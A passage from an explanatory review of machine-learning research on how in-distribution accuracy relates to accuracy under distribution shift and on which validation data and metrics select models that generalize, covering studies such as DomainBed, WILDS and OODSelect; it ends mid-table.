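On CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters, stopping training at a different point or using as little as 1% of the training data only moved models along the line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other pre-deep-learning methods followed the same line as neural networks. Miller and colleagues argue that for shifts like this, the model with the best IID accuracy is also the one to choose for the shifted data.

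### Why accuracies fall on a line

The $R^2$ values in the table are for accuracies on the probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%. The probit of an accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. A straight line through ordinary percentages would eventually pass 100%.

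Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the probit scale arises naturally. There are two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs with each label form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, so its probit accuracy is the expression in brackets. Now let the shift move the centre to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and change the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

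$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. When the dimension $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ and every classifier falls close to the line. With a slope of 0.7, for example, a classifier with 84% IID accuracy would score about 76% after the shift, and one with 97.7% would score about 92%.

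The argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. That is plausible when someone re-collects a test set, but less plausible when someone builds a generalization split around a suspected weakness. HANS, for instance, uses sentences on which a particular shortcut fails, so the shift lowers the accuracy of models that use the shortcut in particular.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains these linear trends without assuming Gaussian data. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each model gets right everything a weaker one does. The test set contains a block of 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the two stronger models get right, and 10% that only the strongest gets right. A shift changes the sizes of these blocks. If both 10% blocks grow or shrink by the same factor, the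 three models stay on a line.

This explanation needs two conditions. One is that stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do. The other is that the shift doesn't change the relevant blocks too unevenly. Mania and Sra give an example for each condition in which it holds without the other:

- If the blocks change from 60%, 10% and 10% to 50%, 40% and 0%, the models score 50%, 90% and 90%. They are still perfectly ordered, but the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.
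- If the models make their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and its re-collection could give scores of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model is then 16 points below the line. With perfectly ordered models, the same shift could move it at most 5.5 points from the line.

Real ImageNet models come close to the first condition. In every pair drawn from 66 of them, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. In about three-quarters of the pairs, this happened on fewer than 5% of images. Mania and Sra don't know why the models are so similar.

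They also doubt that the probit scale has any deep significance. For these 66 models, a straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.998 on the probit scale and 0.988 on the raw percentages, but two straight pieces joined together reach 0.997.

The question-forming networks meet the first condition but not the second. Sentences on which only the hierarchical rule is right make up 0% of the IID data and 100% of the OOD data. This is the most uneven increase possible, and many generalization splits are similarly uneven by design.

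### Shifts without a line

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The most striking is Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, in which a model has to detect tumours. The OOD images come from a hospital absent from training, which stains and photographs its slides differently. Models with about 95% IID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, so random seeds can't fully explain it.

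Artificial noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, the $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This agrees with their Gaussian model, in which a shift preserves the linear trend if it rescales the input distribution but can break the trend if it changes the distribution's shape.

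The relation can also be consistent but nonlinear. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. In Taori and colleagues' results, models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 (76%) score near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. For two models below 76%, IID accuracy therefore doesn't help a developer predict which will do better on ImageNet-A.

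Checking whether IID and OOD accuracies fall on a line normally takes labelled shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that whenever accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other on IID and OOD data do too. Agreement can be measured without labels, so if the agreement rates don't fall on a line, a developer has reason to doubt that the accuracies do.

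Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how common the lines are. They took nine kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies on various image datasets, and tested each copy on related datasets with the same classes. This gave 172 pairs of IID and OOD data, which showed four typical patterns:

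- On some pairs, OOD accuracy rises steadily with IID accuracy.
- On others, the models have nearly the same IID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracies. A plot of one against the other is a vertical line.
- Sometimes every model does badly on the OOD data, whatever its IID accuracy.
- On the remaining pairs, the two accuracies vary with no clear relation.

The vertical lines could appear because the IID test is so easy that good and bad networks score alike. Wenzel and colleagues argue that the same networks should then rank highest on every dataset, but the ranking seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

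They never found a pair of datasets on which OOD accuracy systematically fell as IID accuracy rose. IID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they calculated on IID data, including calibration and resistance to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on other shifted datasets was an even better predictor. They advised developers without such data to maximize IID accuracy, because doing so might not help but seemed unlikely to hurt.

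### Did earlier studies miss the inverse cases?

Teney and colleagues dispute that advice. Their regression analysis had shown that IID and OOD performance can conflict in principle, and they looked for the conflict in real data, starting with Camelyon17. They took ten copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, each pretrained with a different seed. In each copy, they froze everything except the last layer, a linear classifier, and retrained that layer with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

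They also trained classifiers to differ from one another. Each run trained 24 classifiers together, with an extra penalty when two of them responded to the same features of an image. This penalty leads to different ways of solving the task, including some that ordinary training would not produce. Repeating this for every combination of seeds and epochs gave 24,000 more classifiers.

Among ordinary classifiers built on the same frozen network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as IID accuracy rose, mainly because training for more epochs raised IID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The trend is easy to miss because these classifiers' IID accuracies covered such a narrow range. The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range and clearly showed OOD accuracy rising with IID accuracy, peaking and then declining.

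To show how other researchers could have missed the decline, Teney and colleagues replotted their data, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and putting all ten frozen networks on one plot. The plot showed a vertical line like those of Wenzel and colleagues, and the decline was no longer visible. The frozen networks differ a good deal in overall OOD accuracy, and these differences hide the smaller changes from epoch to epoch.

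Teney and colleagues argue more generally that earlier studies sampled too narrow a set of models. Researchers usually vary the architecture, but different architectures trained in the same way often learn similar features. Many researchers also discard models with less than the best IID accuracy, which removes those that might have generalized better despite lower IID accuracy. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark study that tuned every method for IID accuracy, reached 98 to 99% with all of them, and reported no correlation between IID and OOD accuracy. With so little variation in IID accuracy, a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

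Teney and colleagues then trained ordinary architectures on five more datasets, using plain ERM and several common ways of reweighting or mixing the training examples. They ran each method with ten seeds and recorded IID accuracy and accuracy on shifted data after every epoch.

| Task | Shift | Relation between IID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning research abstracts to subjects | Different years | Clear trade-off |
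| Recognizing types of bird (Waterbirds) | Link between bird and background reversed | Clear trade-off |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst-scoring group | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, hardly any with a linear classifier |
| Classifying yearbook portraits by sex | Different years | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the top |
| Predicting return to hospital | Different years | Mostly positive |

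They count the first four as inverse relations "to different extent", but these cases vary a lot in strength. Waterbirds is also an artificial dataset, and its creators built in the reversal that produces the trade-off. The abstracts are therefore the clearest natural example of the five. Developers also wouldn't normally train the diverse classifiers used on Camelyon17.

Still, one natural example is enough to refute the idea that raising IID accuracy never hurts accuracy on shifted data, and Camelyon17 provides one even without the diverse classifiers. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show how common such cases are. They also don't contradict the lines found by Miller and colleagues, which held across successive epochs too, but on other datasets. Miller and colleagues had also found no line on Camelyon17.

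### Noisy labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a condition that can reverse the usual relation between IID accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. Training labels are often wrong, especially in large datasets collected automatically, and a large enough network can memorize the wrong labels along with the right ones.

The first experiment used handwritten digits with an added colour that partly predicted the label. Networks classified each digit as less than 5 or not. Some of the training labels were flipped, and each network was trained until it fit every training label, including the flipped ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. OOD accuracy rose with IID accuracy when few labels were flipped, but fell as IID accuracy rose when many were flipped.

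Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal with satellite images, after linking each label to a geographic region and applying label noise with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models of several architectures. The sign of the relation depended on the labels and on how completely the models fitted them:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
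| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

The spurious link with region was present in every row, so it can't reverse the relation by itself. A noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary labelling errors matter. It does show that early stopping can have opposite effects on different data. Stopping early kept the network from memorizing noise here, but on COGS, whose labels contain no errors, it lost much of the network's generalization accuracy.

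Their theory explains why memorized noise is harmful after a shift. Suppose a few features determine the true label, and many "nuisance" features have nothing to do with it. A linear classifier can't fit a wrong label using the true features, so it gives weight to nuisance features that happen to single out that example. On IID data these weights may do little damage. If a shift then moves the nuisance features, their effects can add up. For an input that the classifier assigns to the positive class, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift reverses the decision with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

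$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, and $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, and $\sigma$ measures how random the shift is. The classifier's largest margin, $C$, is its highest score on any input it classifies as positive. The bound applies when $C \le k\tau\gamma$, so that the shift's combined effect across the nuisance features can outweigh any margin.

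More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. At a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and a model must use more nuisance features to fit them. In simulations with a linear classifier and noisy labels, enlarging the training set raised IID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

On many OOD benchmarks, plotting OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy gives a rising line, which is odd if spurious features are as common as many researchers believe. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the benchmarks. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that the line disappears when these conditions hold.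 It then audits the leading OOD datasets and finds that most still show the line. It calls these datasets "misspecified" because they don't contain the kind of shift they are supposed to test.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the robust model scores 95% everywhere and the spurious model scores 97% on IID data. If the spurious feature still matched 96% of the labels after a shift, the spurious model would stay ahead, so the model with higher IID accuracy would also have higher OOD accuracy. The ranking reverses only if the match falls below 95%. The spurious model can therefore score higher even on a test set that differs from the training data in many ways. For better tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change how features relate to labels.

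Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, suggest that harmful shifts are often present but hidden by averaging. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of those examples, of a chosen size, on which the correlation between IID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method uses gradient descent to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each example.

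The table shows the largest subset of each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
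| PACS (drawn objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A correlation of −0.3 is weak, since it accounts for only 9% of the variation, but some subsets show a much stronger negative correlation. The correlation is −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 chest X-rays, compared with 0.86 on the full set. It is −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 wildlife photographs, compared with 0.89 on all of them.

A model with better IID accuracy can be less accurate on most of a test set and still be more accurate on the whole set. For example, if it loses one point on 77% of the examples and gains ten points on the remaining 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

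### Is the result built into the search?

OODSelect searches for inverse correlations, so finding them is not surprising in itself. Even if correctness on each image were unrelated to IID accuracy, about half of the images would show a slightly negative correlation by chance, and a search could collect them. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by using one group of models to select the examples and a separate group to compute the reported correlation. A subset that only reflected chance would show no correlation in the second group.

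Models of the same family may share quirks, however, so the subsets were also selected using some architectures and tested on others. The inverse correlation on chest X-rays weakened but didn't disappear. Rank correlations gave similar results, so a few unusual models probably didn't produce the effect. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so OODSelect isn't just picking out difficult images.

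These checks hold out models but not images, since the same X-rays were used to find the subset and to measure the correlation. The result therefore shows that better IID models reliably do worse on these particular images, but not that they would do worse on new images of some recognizable kind. To show that, researchers would need a description of the subset that they could apply to new data, and the study provides little of this kind. In the chest X-rays, a diagnosis labelled "Pleural Other" is somewhat more common in the subset than overall (68% against 61%). For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models propose descriptions such as "motion blur", but found the results inconsistent.

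Labelling errors, as well as spurious features, can produce an inverse correlation. If a test image has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to predict the true class and be marked wrong. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified examples is evidence against labelling errors as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out that they contribute. The safest conclusion is that, whatever the cause, an average over a whole OOD set can hide a large group of examples on which choosing a model by IID accuracy is a mistake.

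### A strong trend can be useless for close calls

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the different ranges of IID accuracy they cover. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had IID accuracies from 21% to 83%, but a developer choosing a final model is usually comparing candidates within a percentage point of each other.

Suppose OOD accuracy follows a line with a slope of 1.1, roughly the slope for ImageNet, and each model deviates from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If IID accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the line accounts for about 98% of the variation in OOD accuracy, and the fit looks almost perfect on a plot. For two models whose IID accuracies differ by $g$ points, the chance that the one with higher IID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy is $\Phi(1.1g / (2\sqrt{2}))$.

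| Difference in IID accuracy | Expected difference in OOD accuracy | Chance that the better IID model wins on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.55 points | 58% |
| 2 points | 2.2 points | 78% |
| 5 points | 5.5 points | 97% |
| 10 points | 11 points | over 99.9% |

When two models' IID accuracies differ by half a percentage point, the IID score is little better than chance at predicting which will do better on shifted data. In Recht and colleagues' study, the best model on the original ImageNet test set scored 82.9% and the fourth-best scored 82.5%. On the new images, both scored 72.2%, and the model that had been fourth ranked first.

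When deviations are larger, even a big lead in IID accuracy doesn't reliably predict which model will be more accurate on OOD data. The 100 copies of BERT had a standard deviation of 17 points on subject-object swaps. If the standard deviation is 17 points instead of 2, a model with a half-point IID lead has a 51% chance of being more accurate on OOD data, and a model with a ten-point lead has only a 68% chance.

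The deviations need not be random, either. Imagine three architectures, each with an early and a late checkpoint:

| Architecture | Early checkpoint, IID / OOD | Late checkpoint, IID / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% / 46% | 60.5% / 43% |
| B | 75.0% / 63% | 75.5% / 60% |
| C | 90.0% / 80% | 90.5% / 77% |

Across all six checkpoints, IID accuracy accounts for 98% of the variation in OOD accuracy. A developer who selects by IID accuracy will correctly choose architecture C but will choose the wrong checkpoint every time. The declines that Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17 resemble the drop in OOD accuracy from each early checkpoint to its late counterpart.

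Ties close to 100% are harder to interpret because the probit scale stretches small differences there. On that scale, IID accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% are as far apart as 50% and 74%. If a severe shift lowered both networks by three probit units, they would score about 54% and 76%, still on a common line. On an IID test set of 1,000 examples, however, the weaker network has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so a developer could easily see a tie, whereas a test set of 100,000 would separate them.

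## Which validation data picks the model that generalizes best?

When models are nearly tied in distribution, their IID scores are a poor guide to which will do better after a shift. An alternative is to validate on shifted data. To test this, researchers train one pool of models, select from it with different validation sets, and score each selected model on the same shifted test set. Because the pool is the same each time, a consistent difference in test scores must come from the validation data.

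### DomainBed's three rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran a large comparison of this kind. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out.

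For each training method and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them by three rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training domain, pools these examples, and selects the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is the IID rule.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains several trial models with each setting, each missing one of the training domains, and scores each trial model on the domain it missed. The setting with the highest average wins, and the developer retrains with it on all the training domains.
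- Test-domain validation is oracle selection. To limit its advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look at the test domain per setting, at the end of training, so the oracle could not choose among checkpoints.

They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

The test domain is always new, so leave-one-domain-out looks like the better rehearsal for it. But for ERM it gave the worst results of the three:

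| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Leave-one-domain-out validation trails training-domain validation by 3.2 points, and Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.5 of them. On the other six datasets, the average deficit is 0.8 points, and PACS accounts for half of that. Nearly all of the oracle's lead comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. On the remaining datasets, choosing a model with test-domain data would have helped little or not at all.

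The choice of rule still mattered more than the choice of training method. ERM's average differed by five points between the worst and best rules, while none of the eight other methods beat ERM by more than one point under any rule.

### Why the held-out domains misled

Colored MNIST shows how validation on shifted data can fail badly. It contains handwritten digits in two classes, low and high. A digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in every domain, because a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. Each digit also has one of two colours, and the domains differ only in how often the colour matches the label. The table shows ERM's accuracy with each domain as the test domain.

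| Colour matches label in test domain | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7% | 46.0% | 72.3% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

In the first row, colour matches 80% of the labels in one training domain and 10% in the other. Across both domains it matches about 45%, so it is nearly useless for predicting the label, and a network trained on both learns shape and scores close to 75%.

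Leave-one-domain-out never evaluates such a network, because each of its trial models trains on a single domain. In the 80% domain, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and a trial model that learns this scores about 10% on the held-out domain. In the 10% domain, reversed colour is an even better predictor, and a trial model that learns the reversed rule scores about 20% on the other domain. Settings that train the network well therefore average about 15%. A network that learns nothing and guesses would score 50%, so leave-one-domain-out selects a setting that produces one.

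The final scores fit this account. On the same test domain, ERM scored 46%, and five of the other eight methods scored between 49% and 51%, which is what guessing would give.

The last row shows a different failure. Colour matches 90% and 80% of the labels in the two training domains, so it looks reliable whether the developer pools them or holds one out. Both rules therefore select a network that follows colour and is right on 10% of the test examples. The candidates included a better model, trained with invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. The oracle selected that model, which scored 65.2%, while the two legitimate rules selected models from the same method that scored about 10%.

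Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that model selection is itself a learning problem and requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. Training-domain validation assumes that they are similar. Leave-one-domain-out assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains roughly as they differ from each other. Three domains in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time are close to the worst case for that assumption, so the small deficit on the other six datasets is a fairer measure of leave-one-domain-out. Part of that deficit may arise because the trial models train on fewer domains than the final model, so the best settings for them may not be the best for the final model.

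### Separate shifted sets and worst groups

With a dedicated OOD validation set, a developer doesn't need trial models and can score the actual candidates, each trained on all the training domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, supplies such sets. For Camelyon17, its tumour-detection dataset, a developer trains on three hospitals, validates on a fourth and tests on a fifth. For satellite images, the validation years fall between the training years and the test years. Data held out for validation, such as the fourth hospital's images, can't be used for training.

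Selecting a model on the fourth hospital's data, as in WILDS, is useful only if models that perform well on that hospital's stains and microscopes also tend to perform well on the fifth hospital's. The developer has to assume this, because they can't check it with only one validation hospital.

Some shifts change only how common different kinds of example are. In that case, a developer can select for robustness without collecting any shifted data. Suppose 95% of the bird photographs in a validation set show the usual background for the species and 5% show an unusual one:

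| Model | Usual background | Unusual background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 96.1% |
| B | 96% | 80% | 95.2% |

Average accuracy picks model A. Worst-group validation scores each group separately and picks the model with the highest lowest-group score, which is model B. If examples with unusual backgrounds became the majority after a shift, B would be much more accurate than A.

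In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing the groups or classes in the training data matched the worst-group accuracy of more elaborate methods. They also found that knowing which group each example belongs to matters more for selecting a model than for training one. A developer who can afford only a limited number of group labels should therefore label the validation set first.

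Worst-group validation requires the rare group to occur in the data, so it can't be used for splits like SCAN's "add jump", where the IID data contain no combined "jump" commands. The score on a rare group is also noisy. A group that makes up 5% of a validation set of 1,000 photographs has only 50 images, and an accuracy of 80% on 50 images has a standard error of almost six percentage points.

### More training data raises the stakes

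In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied the amount of training data, which DomainBed had kept fixed. They used eight prediction tasks on tabular data, such as forecasting the weather, estimating delivery times and detecting bank fraud. Each task's full training set had between about five and ten million rows, and they trained on nested subsets that started at 10,000 rows. Seven of the tasks had validation and test sets from later periods than the training data, while the eighth, a search-ranking task, used different queries. For comparison, they also set aside IID validation and test sets from the training period.

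They then tuned two kinds of model, a plain neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They tuned each kind twice, once on the OOD validation set and once on the IID one, with the same training rows and tuning budget. The validation set determined both the hyperparameters and when training stopped.

The choice of validation data made little difference to OOD results until training sets reached about a million rows. Beyond that, models selected on IID data kept improving on the IID test as the training set grew, but their OOD results got worse on several tasks. Models selected on OOD data generally improved or levelled off. The divergence was clearest for MLPs on the weather, flight delay and cooking time tasks. LightGBM mostly showed smaller OOD gains or a mild decline.

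A separate experiment by Rubachev and colleagues suggests why. They trained 95,700 MLPs of 11 widths, from about ten thousand to ten million parameters, with 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay at each width. They saved the scores at regular intervals so they could apply either validation set to the same runs. Larger networks did better on the IID tests for almost every task, and their advantage grew with the size of the training set. But on the OOD tests, networks with about 100,000 parameters were usually as good as any.

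So the two validation sets select increasingly different models as the amount of data grows. A plausible explanation is that a large network with millions of rows can learn fine details of the training period, which improve its IID validation score but no longer hold later. A small training set contains too little information to learn those details reliably, so trying to fit them doesn't improve the IID validation score. Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result in simulations with noisy labels, where more data raised IID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. Here it appears in ordinary commercial and scientific data.

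The effect can be small. On cooking times, even with OOD validation, increasing the data from 10,000 to nine million rows lowered the MLP's error by only 2.7%. The direction of the effect is more concerning than its size, because developers usually expect more data to be safe.

### Evidence in favour of IID validation

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where shifted validation data did slightly worse than in-distribution data. The networks had to name two attributes of an object in an image, such as its shape and colour. About a tenth of the possible combinations never appeared in training and formed the test set. The researchers trained more than 3,600 models on five image datasets, then went back through each training run to see which checkpoint each selection rule would have kept.

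Camposampiero and colleagues used a random 10% of the training data for IID validation and images of one further combination, held out of training, for OOD validation. On average, the checkpoint with the best IID validation score had a test accuracy 9.26 points below the best in its run, compared with 9.97 points for the checkpoint with the best OOD validation score. The team therefore used IID validation for the rest of their work.

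The two rules differ by only 0.71 points, while each loses more than nine points relative to the best checkpoint. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the best of many fluctuating checkpoints owes part of its score to luck. The OOD rule also relied on a single validation combination. If that combination is a small red object, a checkpoint that happens to be biased towards "red" gets a high score, whether or not it can combine attributes in general. Early checkpoints that haven't yet learned the training data well could be selected this way, and the researchers observe that models with good OOD scores are often poorly fitted in distribution. Their experiment is good evidence against validating on a single combination, but it doesn't show how a validation set with twenty combinations would have done.

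Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline polyps, breast tumours and skin lesions, and tested them on images from other institutions. They used the Dice coefficient to measure overlap between the predicted and correct outlines. They chose every setting on IID validation data, then checked whether it was also best on the outside test sets. In five of six searches, another setting did better on at least one test set.

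That count makes IID validation look worse than it was. If four settings were equally good, the one with the best validation score would come first on all of three independent test sets only once in 64 tries. Several of the differences were also smaller than 0.013, the amount by which two runs with the same seed and settings could differ. The search for a learning rate on polyps, one of the five mismatches, shows how well the IID score could do:

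| Learning rate | IID validation | Average of three outside test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.744 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.736 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.709 |

The four rates rank in the same order in both columns. The search counts as a mismatch partly because the rate of 0.003, the worst on average, happened to lead by 0.009 on one of the outside sets.

The mismatch is more serious between LoRA and BitFit, two ways of adapting the same pretrained network to breast ultrasound. LoRA trained about 590,000 parameters at its largest setting, and BitFit trained about 52,000. LoRA scored 0.803 on the IID validation images and BitFit scored 0.785, so a developer would choose LoRA. On images from two other institutions, BitFit scored higher by 0.020 and 0.040, which is more than Kutlusan and Li attribute to noise. These are single runs, the validation set had only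 54 images, and BitFit had the benefit of its own learning-rate search. Still, Rubachev and colleagues found the same pattern in tabular data, where extra capacity improved IID validation scores but did not help after the shift.

Kutlusan and Li did not try an OOD validation set, so their study can't show that one would have chosen better.

### Loss or accuracy?

A developer also has to decide what to measure on the validation set. Loss is the usual choice because it changes more smoothly than accuracy. But on the generalization splits of CFQ and COGS, Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy rose together during training. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have missed later, more accurate checkpoints, even with validation data from those splits.

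The reason is that loss depends on confidence as well as on correctness. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability $c$. If its accuracy is $a$, its average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

When the model is right, its loss is $-\ln c$, which is close to zero if $c$ is high. When it is wrong, its loss is $-\ln(1-c)$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1.

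| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Late | 80% | 99% | 0.93 |

The late checkpoint makes half as many mistakes, but each one has a loss of 4.6 instead of 0.9, so its average loss is higher. If it remained 99% confident in its predictions, it would need an accuracy of about 86% to match the early checkpoint's loss.

Loss can also improve while accuracy falls. A model that is right 90% of the time with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.55. If its confidence rose to 80% and its accuracy dropped to 77%, its loss would fall slightly, to 0.54.

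In distribution, this seldom causes trouble for long, because a network that becomes more confident during training usually becomes more accurate too. After a shift, the network can remain confident even when it is no longer accurate. Veličković and colleagues demonstrated this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and evaluated the checkpoints on new strings of the lengths seen in training and on strings of 128 bits. They measured perplexity, a common score for language models that equals the exponential of the average loss.

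On familiar lengths, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of perplexity was −0.94, so lower perplexity nearly always meant higher accuracy. On the long strings, the correlation was positive. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on long strings had one of the worst perplexities on them, and its predictions were also among the most confident. This was one network on a task known to be hard for Transformers at unfamiliar lengths, so the result shows that the two metrics can conflict severely but not how often they do.

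Averaging the loss over many tokens creates the opposite problem, because a wrong answer can have a low loss. Suppose a network copying 1,000 bits gives the correct value a probability of 99.99% for 999 of them and 0.01% for the remaining one. The average loss is only 0.009, but the copy contains an error and would count as a failure under the scoring used for SCAN and COGS, which requires every token to be right.

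Veličković and colleagues proved that if a Transformer from a wide class can confidently copy a string at every length, then at sufficient length there is another string, different in only one bit, that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. Changing one bit in a very long input hardly changes the network's output, so the network reproduces the original string. The one wrong bit in $N$ adds only about $1/N$ of its loss to the average. The team saw the same trend in Gemma 3 4B, a public language model, when they asked it to copy long rows of zeros that ended in a one.

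It is safer to select models by the metric that the final test will use, which for these datasets is exact-match accuracy. But if every candidate scores 0% on a hard generalization validation set, accuracy can't rank them, and a developer may have to use partial credit or an easier set instead.

### When is shifted validation data worth having?

These results look contradictory, but a simple calculation brings them together. Suppose a developer has $K$ candidates whose true accuracies on the shifted test distribution have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $r$ be the correlation, across the candidates, between validation score and test accuracy. If both are roughly normally distributed, the candidate with the best validation score will on average beat a random choice by

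$$\text{gain} = r\,\sigma\,m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates, the number of settings in each DomainBed search, $m_K$ is about 1.87. With $\sigma$ at 5 points, the gains are:

| Correlation with test accuracy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (perfect oracle) | 9.3 points |
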